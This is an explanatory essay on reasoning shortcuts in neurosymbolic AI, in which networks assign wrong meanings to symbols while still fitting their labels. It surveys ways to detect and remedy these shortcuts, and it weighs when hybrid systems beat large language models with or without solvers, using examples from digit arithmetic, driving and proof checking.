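A solver can search a specific set of rules and examples for shortcuts before anyone trains a network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the meaning of each symbol as an unknown and the training examples as constraints. One of its tasks has the digits 0 to 4, and the only training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two sums fix the meanings of 0 and 1. If each digit must have its own meaning, the other two sums fix the rest. Without that restriction, 2, 3 and 4 could also mean 3, 2 and 3, or 4, 1 and 2. The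 solver can run the check with or without the restriction. Most of the paper's theory covers only one-to-one meanings, but an ordinary network can give two digits the same meaning, so an engineer should run the unrestricted check.

When the solver finds a shortcut, a second program adds constraints until only the intended meaning remains. These checks are slow in the worst case. A shortcut is easy to confirm once found, but deciding that none exists is coNP-complete, as hard as showing that a logical formula can never be true. Counting the shortcuts and finding the smallest repair are also hard.

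### Digit arithmetic

Shortcuts that are possible in theory also occur in training. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, trained three kinds of hybrid: DeepProbLog, networks with a semantic loss, and Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy truth values. One task was to say whether an odd number of three bits were 1, given the bits themselves instead of pictures. The other was to add two handwritten digits. The training data included every combination of bits or digits. Of the models that fitted the labels almost perfectly, all had a shortcut on the bits, and 83% to 100%, depending on the kind of hybrid, had one on the digits. When the models processed each bit or digit separately, the share fell to 0% for every kind of hybrid on both tasks. The requirement about k copies explains why this could work for three bits, since 0, 0, 0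 and 1, 1, 1 have different labels.

Separate processing was not enough when the training data left out most combinations. In the next task, the models saw only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Even and odd digits could then exchange meanings without changing any training sum. In another task, the models saw three pairs of digits and learned the sum, the product or both. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, first for the labels and then for the concepts:

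| Task and training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pairs, no remedy | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| 16 pairs, reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| 16 pairs, entropy term | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| 16 pairs, some concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| 16 pairs, all three remedies | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |
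| Three pairs, sum only | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Three pairs, product only | 100 / 37.6 | 100 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Three pairs, sum and product | 100 / 99.8 | 100 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

A model that guessed digits at random would have a concept score of about 10%, so scores near zero suggest that a model has systematically swapped the digits' meanings, rather than that it has trouble telling the digits apart. The semantic-loss models' label scores are above 99% on every line, so a builder who looked only at those would have no reason to suspect a problem.

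Counting the possible shortcuts does not show which ones a network will learn. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained hybrids on several digit arithmetic tasks and looked for correct answers computed from wrong digits. Xu found 94 cases in 40,000 evaluations, all where the product of two digits was 0. If one factor is 0, the other can be anything. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved as 0 had, every shortcut occurred at 7 instead. Under the theory, 12 other answers were also ambiguous for this architecture, but none of them produced a shortcut.

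Most of these 94 errors may be ordinary misreadings that the rule did not penalize. Based on how often each network confused one digit with another, Xu calculated that chance alone would produce 6.2 such errors per run, compared with the 9.4 observed. Together with the 2023 results, this suggests that shortcuts are common where the rules and data allow symbols to swap meanings completely, and much rarer where separate processing and varied data rule out most such swaps.

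### Driving scenes

Real driving scenes are harder to interpret, because a low concept score may come from a shortcut or simply from poor perception. Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog in 2023 on BDD-OIA, where a system chooses among four actions on the basis of 21 yes-or-no concepts:

| Training | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| With entropy term | 72.1% | 48.1% |
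| With concept labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| With concept labels and entropy term | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| Concept labels only, rules applied afterwards | 64.8% | 60.3% |

Even a network trained directly on the concepts scored only about 60%, so much of the shortfall from 100% comes from perception. The further drop to 39% without concept labels is consistent with shortcuts. For some actions, the network predicted the same concepts whatever the true state was. Adding concept labels lowered action scores by about three points, so choosing a model by its action score would favor one with worse concepts. Poor labels also limited the benefit. In many scenes that called for a left turn, the annotations omitted the concepts needed to infer it, and the network learned to omit them too.

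### Detecting a shortcut

The most direct check is to label the concepts in a test set and compare the labels with the network's outputs. A confusion matrix, which shows how often the network outputs each state for each true state, also shows what a symbol tracks if it doesn't track the concept it is named after. If the network outputs "red light" in most scenes that have a pedestrian but no red light, the engineer knows to label more scenes like these.

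A simpler measure, called concept collapse, is the share of possible states that the network never outputs. If the network outputs "red light only" whenever there is a reason to stop, it uses two of the four states, and its collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A network that swaps pedestrians and red lights uses all four states and has a collapse of 0, so this measure doesn't detect the swap.

An engineer without concept labels can train several networks and compare them. If they give the same actions but differ on when "pedestrian" is true, the action labels do not fix the symbol's meaning. Agreement is weaker evidence that they do, since all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

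The formula for counting shortcuts needs no trained network, but it is hard to evaluate. Two yes-or-no concepts allow 4⁴ = 256 mappings, and three allow 8⁸, or nearly 17 million. A program called countrss turns the count into a logic problem and estimates the number of solutions. To keep the problem manageable, it assumes that the network processes the concepts separately, so it can miss shortcuts in a network that processes them together.

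Takemura and colleagues also use symmetries to identify shortcuts that are the same mistake under different names. Xu points out that their definition assumes all symbols take values from one shared list, whereas a benchmark with coloured objects has separate lists for colour, shape, material and size. Padding these lists to the same length makes 90.91% of the pairs of solutions look unrelated, but a definition that keeps the lists separate relates every pair. An engineer who used the padded version would therefore look for many kinds of fault when there is only one.

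### Concept labels, extra tasks and extra rules

Labelling concepts can in principle remove every shortcut, but it takes a lot of work. A flexible network may fit the labelled combinations of concepts and still be wrong on the others, so in the worst case people have to label examples of every combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no concept. Processing the concepts separately helps, because a label for "pedestrian" then applies whatever the traffic light shows. A large pretrained model can also supply labels with less human effort, but Marconato and colleagues warn that such models sometimes get even basic visual concepts wrong.

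*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) needs far fewer labels. It represents each concept by a prototype, the average of the network's internal representations of a few labelled examples, and classifies new inputs by their distance from the prototypes. If the concepts form well-separated clusters, one labelled example per concept can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling. Handwritten digits form such clusters, but pedestrians may not, since they include a child running, a person in a wheelchair and someone half hidden by a van.

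Extra tasks help only if they separate the states that the original task confuses. Suppose the training data are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If the network must also predict whether the first digit is larger, it can still read 4 and 5 as 3 and 6, and 3 and 2 as 4 and 1. Predicting the product instead also leaves a shortcut, because sums and products stay the same when two numbers change places. A network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets 9 and 20, although Marconato and colleagues recommend the product and write that only the intended meaning then fits. Using the product and the comparison together rules out every shortcut in this example. Each task needs its own labels, and nobody has a general method for finding a suitable set of tasks.

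An expert can also add rules about the concepts. With a rule that red and green lights never appear together, a network can no longer report a pedestrian at a green light as a red light, provided that it recognises the green light and that training includes such scenes. But a wrong rule can do serious damage. If the expert requires exactly one of the two lights and forgets roads without traffic lights, a strict version of the rule gives the true state of those roads a probability of zero.

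*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) therefore makes the expert's rules soft. Breaking a rule with weight λ multiplies a state's probability by e^(−βλ), where β sets the overall strength of the rules. With β = λ = 1, the factor is about 0.37, so a mistaken rule makes the true state less likely but not impossible. The paper proves that the damage from wrong soft rules is bounded, while one wrong strict rule can stop the network from learning. But once the network assigns probability 1 to its reports, the factor cancels out of the training objective, so soft rules can't move it off a shortcut it has already settled on. The paper also finds that expert knowledge helps only when it settles something the labels leave open.

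### Remedies that need no labels

A reconstruction penalty makes the network rebuild the input from its reported concepts and some information about style. If it reads both 2 and 5 as 4, the reported concept doesn't determine which digit to draw. The penalty therefore rules out shortcuts that merge states, but not those that swap them. In the traffic example, only 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 of the 27 mappings keep all the states distinct. Swapping even and odd digits also keeps the digits distinct, which explains why reconstruction alone achieved nothing in that example. Reconstruction also requires a second network, and rebuilding a street scene is far harder than redrawing a digit.

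An entropy term rewards the network for using all the concept values about equally often over a batch of examples. It is easy to add and takes little compute, but it does not favour the right meanings. It also pushes the network to label about half of all scenes as containing a pedestrian, even if pedestrians are much rarer. Contrastive learning trains a network to give the same concepts to slightly altered copies of an image and different concepts to different images. It has a similar effect to reconstruction and is easier to train, but like reconstruction it cannot detect a clean swap.

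In the digit experiments, architectural separation was the most effective remedy that needed no labels, but there each digit comes as its own image. In a street scene, another system first has to find the objects, and its errors carry over to the concepts. A builder may also have to decide in advance which part of the image is relevant to "pedestrian", and that is close to the problem the network was meant to solve.

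Remedies can conflict. Smoothing keeps the network from becoming too certain of any concept, while concept labels and reconstruction push it towards certainty. With all three remedies, two of the three kinds of hybrid scored above 96% on concepts in the 16-pair task, but the semantic-loss models stayed at 47%. Marconato and colleagues suggest that these models have too much freedom because a separate neural layer predicts the label.

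### Models that report uncertainty about their concepts

If no practical remedy removes a shortcut, a hybrid can at least express uncertainty about which meaning is right. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as assigning equal probability to all the concept states that the data cannot distinguish. In practice, ordinary hybrids tend to be very confident even about badly grounded concepts.

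One cause is that most hybrids treat their concepts as independent once the image is given. Suppose a scene has a pedestrian and no red light, and the network cannot know which of the two symbols should be on. It should give "pedestrian only" and "red light only" a probability of 0.5 each. With independent outputs, the closest it can come is 0.5 for each symbol, which also gives "neither" a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The car would stop with a probability of only 0.75. Training penalises this and pushes the network to become certain of at least one symbol, with no evidence for which.

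A method called bears avoids the problem by training several networks to fit the same labels with different concepts. If one network reports the lone pedestrian as "pedestrian only" and another as "red light only", both give a high probability that the car must stop, and so does their average. But the average gives only an intermediate probability that a pedestrian is present. Under the rule for emergency vehicles, a car that proceeds only when the road is almost certainly clear of people would therefore stay stopped. Five to ten networks have been enough in experiments, but they multiply the computation needed for training. NeSyDM, a newer method, uses a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. It did at least as well as bears at matching confidence to accuracy and at identifying concepts in unfamiliar data.

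This uncertainty shows where concept labels would help most, though it does not correct any symbols itself. In tests with BEARS, using it to choose which concepts people should label repaired shortcuts with fewer labels than using an ordinary hybrid's confidence. The networks have to be different enough for this to work, because if they all classify pedestrians as red lights, their average will be wrong but have high confidence.

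### Explanations, reuse and proofs

Some shortcuts don't need fixing. If a car only has to stop for obstacles, mislabelling a bin as a bollard makes no difference, and the car's actions are still guaranteed to obey the rules. Shortcuts cause problems when people use the symbols for another purpose.

A hybrid can explain an action by listing the symbols and rules that led to it. Marra and colleagues note that this explanation is faithful to the symbolic component but does not show how the network arrived at the symbols. If the network has learned a shortcut, "I stopped because of a red light" can be wrong about what was on the street even though it correctly describes the calculation. A safety inspector can trust the explanation only as far as someone has tested the symbol "red light" against real scenes.

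Another check is to change the rules. If a hybrid for adding digits has the right symbols, an engineer can replace addition with subtraction without further training. A hybrid that reads 3 and 5 as two 4s gives the right sum but the wrong difference, 0. Adding a new symbol can also spread an old error. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that already confuses pedestrians with red lights. When it learns to stop for stop signs, it may extend "red light" to cover them too.

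Proofs depend on the symbols in the same way. It is easy to prove that a hybrid that adds two digits gives an answer at least as large as either digit. Bembenek and Murray point out that without correct symbols, the proof covers only the digits the network perceived, not the ones on the paper. For the car, the rule guarantees a stop whenever the symbol "pedestrian" is on. As with a specification network, the share of pedestrian scenes that the symbol misses is an upper bound on the share in which the car drives on. If the network reports every pedestrian as a red light, the symbol misses them all and the bound is 100%. The car may still stop every time, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

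The problem can spread if another carmaker uses this hybrid's "pedestrian" output as a specification network. Pedestrians never activate that output, so a proof could succeed even for a car that never stops for them. Before relying on such a proof, an engineer should measure how often the output detects real pedestrians, including in scenes where the light is green.

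## Deciding whether a hybrid is worth building

A hybrid takes more work than a plain network, because someone has to obtain the rules, label at least some concepts and check that each symbol represents the concept it is named after. Researchers who favour hybrids expect four benefits: people can change the rules without retraining, they can reuse and test the parts separately, some constraints always hold, and training needs less data. Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues (2021) make this case in *Neurosymbolic Programming* for programs that combine ordinary code with neural networks. They describe these benefits as potential, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

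### The engineering case

Belle's *On the relevance of logic for AI* describes two advantages that the AI pioneer John McCarthy saw in writing a system's knowledge in a formal language: outsiders can inspect it, and people can improve the system's behaviour by making statements to it. If a new law lets emergency vehicles pass red lights, an engineer can add a condition to the traffic rule and leave the perception network alone. Similarly, DeepProbLog's digit network moved from one-digit to two-digit sums without retraining. But a new rule works only if the symbols are right, so a reasoning shortcut can cancel this benefit. A user can also add a rule to a large language model's prompt, but the model may fail to apply it, whereas a symbolic component applies it every time.

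PROPEL, a system that learned to drive a simulated race car, shows what inspection can look like. Its program for the accelerator fits on two lines and uses two of the car's 29 sensors. If the car is closely aligned with the track, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.45, and otherwise for 0.39. An engineer who thinks the car goes too fast when it is out of line can see that 0.39 is the number to lower.

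Chaudhuri and colleagues give HOUDINI, a 2018 system, as an example of reuse. It can train a network to detect a digit in an image, then use the same network in a program that counts how often the digit occurs in a list of images. The program does the counting, so the network has nothing new to learn. A tester can also check the detector separately and work out how reliable it will be on a whole list before anyone runs the counting program. If the detector is right on 99% of images and its errors are independent, it makes no mistake on a list of 20 images about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

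The strongest reason to build a hybrid is to get guarantees. In Communications of the ACM's *Neurosymbolic AI*, Chaudhuri gives the example of a bank transfer, in which money that leaves one account must always appear in another, even if the bank's software contains neural networks. To prove such a property, Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest replacing the network's decision with an arbitrary choice and showing that the program is safe for every possible choice, which means it is safe with any network.

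Suppose a planning network proposes what the car should do, and a short program brakes if the symbol "pedestrian" or "red light" is on and otherwise carries out the proposal. The traffic rule requires braking only when one of those symbols is on, and the program then brakes whatever the network proposed, so the car always follows the rule. This proof holds even for planning networks far too large for any verifier, because the program can overrule them. But nothing overrules the perception network that sets the symbols, so the car may still miss a pedestrian.

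The evidence on data is more mixed. CORE-RL, a method for training controllers, adds a network's output to that of a hand-written program:

h(s) = e(s) + f(s),

where s is the current state, e the program and f the network. The network only has to learn a correction. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that this makes the results of training less variable, in theory and in experiments, and that it can also improve performance if the hand-written program is reasonably good.

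*NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on robots. Its system turns an instruction into a plan of simple steps and tracks which step the robot has reached. After training on few demonstrations, it succeeded on 76.5% of a standard set of tasks, compared with 71.2% for the network it was built on. On a real robot, success rose from 40% to 60%. The system also learned from its own successful practice attempts, so the plan may not account for the whole gain. As with DeepProbLog's head start on the addition task, explicit knowledge reduces the amount of training data needed when that knowledge is correct.

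### The scientific case

Scientists often want a description of what they study more than a working product. Chaudhuri and colleagues give an example from animal behaviour research, in which a system called NEAR learned a short program that detects when one mouse sniffs another. They interpret the program as classifying the mice as sniffing if they are close together or, if they are not, only if their accelerations are similar. A biologist can argue with this description, for instance by asking whether it would count two mice asleep side by side as sniffing. In cosmology, researchers trained a network on a simulation of the universe and extracted an equation for the excess matter in clumps of dark matter.

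Logic can also describe minds. In *Neural-symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2017) list understanding cognition among their field's goals. They describe a cycle in which researchers translate knowledge into a network, train it on examples, run it and extract what it has learned. They concede that most proofs of equivalence between networks and symbolic systems show only that a counterpart exists, not how to find it.

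To build a hybrid, a theorist has to specify what perception passes on to reasoning. Suppose a theory says that reasoning receives only symbols and depends only on the form of an argument. A hybrid built this way would reject "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" as firmly as it would reject the same argument with invented words. But people's knowledge of the world interferes with their judgements of validity, as Griffiths and colleagues note, and language models show the same weakness. So the theory is wrong about people, or at least omits some way that their beliefs affect their reasoning.

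### Whether minds need symbols

The traditional argument for symbols in the mind starts from people's ability to combine known ideas in new ways, produce sentences nobody has said before and learn from a few examples. Symbolic systems can do these things by design, and for a long time neural networks could not, so symbols seemed the best explanation of human thought.

Griffiths and colleagues reply that networks now do all three. Language models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to be in their training data. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, produced had a syntactic structure found in none of its training sentences. Meta-learning has given networks a preference for short rules, as in the experiments with few examples. If a system without built-in symbols has the same abilities as people, those abilities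 are no longer evidence that human minds use symbols.

The argument is stronger where people depart from the rules. In experiments on combining ideas, people used rough heuristics that a purely symbolic model does not predict. Networks trained by meta-learning best matched the variety of human answers. A network may therefore explain both the rule-like behaviour and the exceptions.

Griffiths and colleagues still see a role for symbols. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and how it solves it. "Stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" can correctly describe a driver's problem even if nothing in the driver's brain resembles a formula. They also point out that the networks in question learned from language, computer code and mathematics, which are symbolic systems. Nobody knows whether networks could acquire these abilities without such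 training.

Researchers also don't know whether a network that behaves as if it used symbols has in effect built them internally. They have traced how a language model completes "John gave a drink to", but the mechanism they found fails when the sentence's syntax changes slightly. To settle the question for people, Griffiths and colleagues want tests that compare errors and reaction times, as well as interventions inside the networks.

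Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, takes a more sweeping view, according to Communications of the ACM. He sees no need for any special mechanism for symbols in a network. Belle replies that symbolic AI never depended on finding symbols in the brain. People worked out arithmetic and built calculators long before they knew much about neurons, and they built aeroplanes without copying birds' feathers.

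The success of networks removes one old reason for an engineer to build a hybrid, which was that networks could not follow rules at all. But it does not guarantee that a network will always follow a rule, because one that nearly always does may still break it.

### The scaling objection

Engineers have a more practical reason to doubt hybrids, which is that a general model may overtake a hand-designed system without anyone working on the task. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) make part of this case in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, although they favor hybrids. They compared hybrids with specially trained perception networks to hybrids in which a general model, given only a prompt, supplied the symbols. The trained systems led by 11 to 31 percentage points on three benchmarks, and the prompted ones led by 15 and 39 points on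 the other two. The prompted systems generally caught up as their models got larger.

Some of the trained systems' lead came from symbols that described the input incorrectly. One task was to name a plant from a photograph of its leaf. When only the trained system was right, people judged its description of the leaf's edge wrong 59% of the time and its description of the leaf's shape wrong 60% of the time.

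General models have also caught up in reasoning, the symbolic component's own territory. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave language models 360 new planning tasks, such as moving packages between cities or stacking blocks in a set order. The models had no tools. In a second version, random strings replaced all the meaningful names, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program:

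| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Best planning program | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro identified four of the eight kinds of task from their structure alone, so memory may have helped it on those. On the other four kinds, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total when the names changed. The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date.

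The planning programs still have advantages. They are clearly better at finding the shortest plan. They also run on one processor core and often finish within seconds, while the language models need large clusters of graphics processors and far more energy. A separate program, VAL, checked every plan the language models proposed and rejected the invalid ones, so the experiment used a propose-and-check hybrid. The tasks were already written in a formal language, so nobody had to translate them.

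### What hybrids add on logical tasks

Two comparisons from November 2026 start from ordinary language. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, gave five language models of various sizes a set of statements and asked whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain. (In PrOntoQA, the easiest set, it was only true or false.) They tested seven methods, including the three in the table below. The model could reason briefly in words, or translate the whole problem into logic for a theorem prover. In their own method, the model writes a proof in steps, and the prover checks a translation of each step separately. If the model's verdict is "uncertain", the prover then tries to reach the conclusion, or its opposite, from the original statements and the steps that passed. The table gives average accuracy:

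| Problem set | Reasoning in words | Whole problem translated | Steps checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO, written by experts | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.4% |
| ProverQA, six to nine steps | 65.0% | 71.5% | 78.8% |
| ProofWriter | 87.0% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| PrOntoQA | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |

The whole-problem translation in the table did worse than plain reasoning on FOLIO, because one badly translated sentence can make the result for the whole problem wrong. Checking single steps limits the effect of such an error. The closest competitor on FOLIO and ProverQA was Logic-LM, an earlier system that revises its translation when the solver reports an error. It averaged 83.1% on FOLIO and 73.9% on ProverQA. Across all the sets, the prover corrected 326 "uncertain" verdicts and made 19 correct ones wrong. But the system never changes a model's "true" or "false" answer, even when it is wrong, so this hybrid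 raises accuracy without guaranteeing a correct answer.

*From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) tests a hybrid on zebra puzzles, in which clues such as "the cat's owner lives next to the doctor" determine who lives in which house. A language model turns each clue into a constraint, and an exact solver finds the arrangement. If the solver finds no solution or more than one, the model has to revise its constraints. With a 24-billion-weight model, the hybrid solved 97.9% of a standard puzzle set. The best language model on the public leaderboard, OpenAI's o3-mini from January 2025, solved 91.7% on its own.

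The difference grew with the size of the puzzle. One model with 30 billion weights solved 99.4% of the smallest puzzles alone and 98.4% with the solver. It solved 6.5% of the largest alone and 88.5% with the solver. However, the models working alone were limited to 4,096 tokens (pieces of text), which is very little for a large puzzle, and Skaisgiris and colleagues did not run any of the leading models. The solver's success on large puzzles is still informative, because they require a lot of search but little interpretation. A puzzle with a mistranslated clue can also still have exactly one solution, and the system would then accept a wrong answer.

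*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) found a similar pattern with GPT-4o, now an old model. Writing a program for a solver raised GPT-4o's score on hard zebra puzzles from 8.9% to 62.1%. On science questions that rely on unstated facts, its score fell from 81.8% to 27.4%, because the programs left those facts out. He and Wang conclude that a solver helps when the search is large and the problem states nearly everything needed to solve it. The planning results suggest that strong models can now handle more of the search themselves, so the size of search that justifies a solver keeps growing.

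Hybrid researchers reply that their systems still get better results from smaller models. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes agents that carry out long tasks from what they see. With an explicit planner, open models of 4 to 27 billion weights did substantially better than larger models that chose actions directly from images, and they produced less text. *REASON* (2026) claims more broadly that small hybrids can match or exceed much larger closed models. Stein and colleagues also want to keep the explicit program. On questions about family relationships, a general model with a program stayed accurate as the number of reasoning steps grew, while the same model without one fell behind. They could also trace wrong answers to a particular symbol.

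The two approaches are converging, since a language model that calls a solver is a hybrid even if its builders don't call it one. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) trains language models to write formulas for solvers. On a yes-or-no puzzle, a wrong formula can produce the right answer by luck, much as a reasoning shortcut can. Sun and Meel therefore give one point for the right answer and another if the formula is logically equivalent to the correct one, plus 0.1 each for the right format and a program that runs. A right answer thus earns 1.2 points if the formula is wrong and 2.2 if it is correct. The scaling objection is therefore strongest against hybrids with specially trained perception and a fixed design, and much weaker against keeping an exact solver or checker.

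### Separate parts or one logical network

Researchers who build hybrids also disagree about whether the neural and symbolic components should be separate. Asim Munawar of IBM told Communications of the ACM that separate systems are "not the right approach". IBM's logical neural networks have no boundary between the two parts, and they can learn rules in training that nobody gave them. Besold and colleagues describe a similar ideal, a system that runs as a network but people can read as logic.

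Chen (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, built one system of each kind. In the single network, every neuron takes two inputs, a and b, and computes

c = σ(w₁a + w₂b + w₃ab + w₄),

where σ is the logistic function. With w₁ = w₂ = 10, w₃ = −10 and w₄ = −5, the output is about 0.01 when both inputs are 0 and 0.99 otherwise, which is "or". Changing w₃ to −20 gives "one or the other, but not both", which an ordinary unit cannot represent. After training, each neuron becomes the nearest of the 16 possible logic gates. On a small set of breast cancer data, this network reached 78.6% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for an ordinary network. On census data, the two were almost equal.

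In the system with separate parts, a language model writes relevant facts, a second model translates them into a logic program, and a solver derives the answer. The system correctly answered 54.5% of a set of general yes-or-no questions, while the first model scored 60.6% by reasoning in words. Most of the loss came from translation. For example, if one fact mentions "1519" and another mentions "16th century", the solver cannot connect them.

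Chen nevertheless considers separate parts more promising, because their reasoning is easier to follow and they keep the language model's general knowledge. The experiments give this conclusion little support, since they used different tests for the two systems and the language models were small and old. The choice probably depends on the task. A single logical network suits tasks where the aim is to discover rules from data with named features, such as laboratory results. If people already know the rules and expect to change them, separate parts are more suitable, because an engineer can edit a rule without changing the network, and training the network further cannot erase the rule.

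### Four questions before building

**Can a program decide the predicate exactly?** If so, the program should make the final decision, though a network can propose answers for it to check. If nobody can define the predicate, as with "pedestrian", a network has to decide whether it holds, and any guarantee about the world then depends on tests of that network.

The builders of a hybrid need enough concept labels to test each symbol, including in rare combinations, even if a pretrained model supplies the symbols without further training. Without a labelled test set, they should not rely on the hybrid's explanations or assume that its symbols will work under new rules, so they lose much of the reason to build it.

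A hybrid can save time overall if the rules change often enough. Suppose it takes 12 weeks longer to build than a plain network, but each rule change takes one week, compared with four weeks of retraining and testing for the plain network. The hybrid then makes up the extra build time after four changes.

**How serious are the errors, and which part causes them?** A general model is good enough for a photo app, where occasionally mislabelling a holiday picture does little harm. When errors are serious, builders should find out which part causes them before paying for a symbolic component. Suppose a car fails to stop ten times in a long test, nine times because it missed a pedestrian and once because it detected one and drove on. Perfect rules would prevent only the one failure in which it detected the pedestrian, so most of the money should go into improving perception.

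### A driving rule

For the traffic rule, the answers favour a hybrid with separate parts. "Pedestrian" has no exact definition, but people can label pedestrians and traffic lights in images, and a carmaker can afford to pay them. An error can kill someone, and the rules vary by place. For example, most of the United States allows drivers to turn right at a red light after stopping, while most of Europe does not.

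The carmaker should therefore train or adapt the perception network with concept labels, rather than only with the labels "stop" and "go", and let a short program overrule the planning network. The program can also take account of the cost of errors. If failing to stop for a pedestrian costs M and stopping needlessly costs F, the car should stop when the probability p of a pedestrian satisfies

p > F / (F + M).

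If a failure to stop is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability that it needs to is above 0.01, far below the cut-off of 0.5 in the earlier examples. This works only if the network's probabilities are accurate, so the carmaker has to test those too. A regulator can see an explicit threshold and argue about it.

### A proof-checking task

The answers are different for checking formal proofs. "Each step follows from earlier ones by the fixed rules" is a predicate that a program can decide exactly, so nobody needs concept labels or a trained checker. The rules rarely change, so it hardly matters that a hybrid makes them easy to change. A hybrid is worth building here mainly because mathematicians may rely on a false theorem for years, while running the checker takes little compute. The best design is therefore the simplest one, in which the strongest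 available model proposes proofs and a checker such as Lean accepts or rejects them. A better model can replace the old one at any time without weakening the guarantee.

If the task starts from a proof in ordinary language, a person still has to judge whether the formal translation means what the mathematician meant, because that is no easier to define exactly than "pedestrian".
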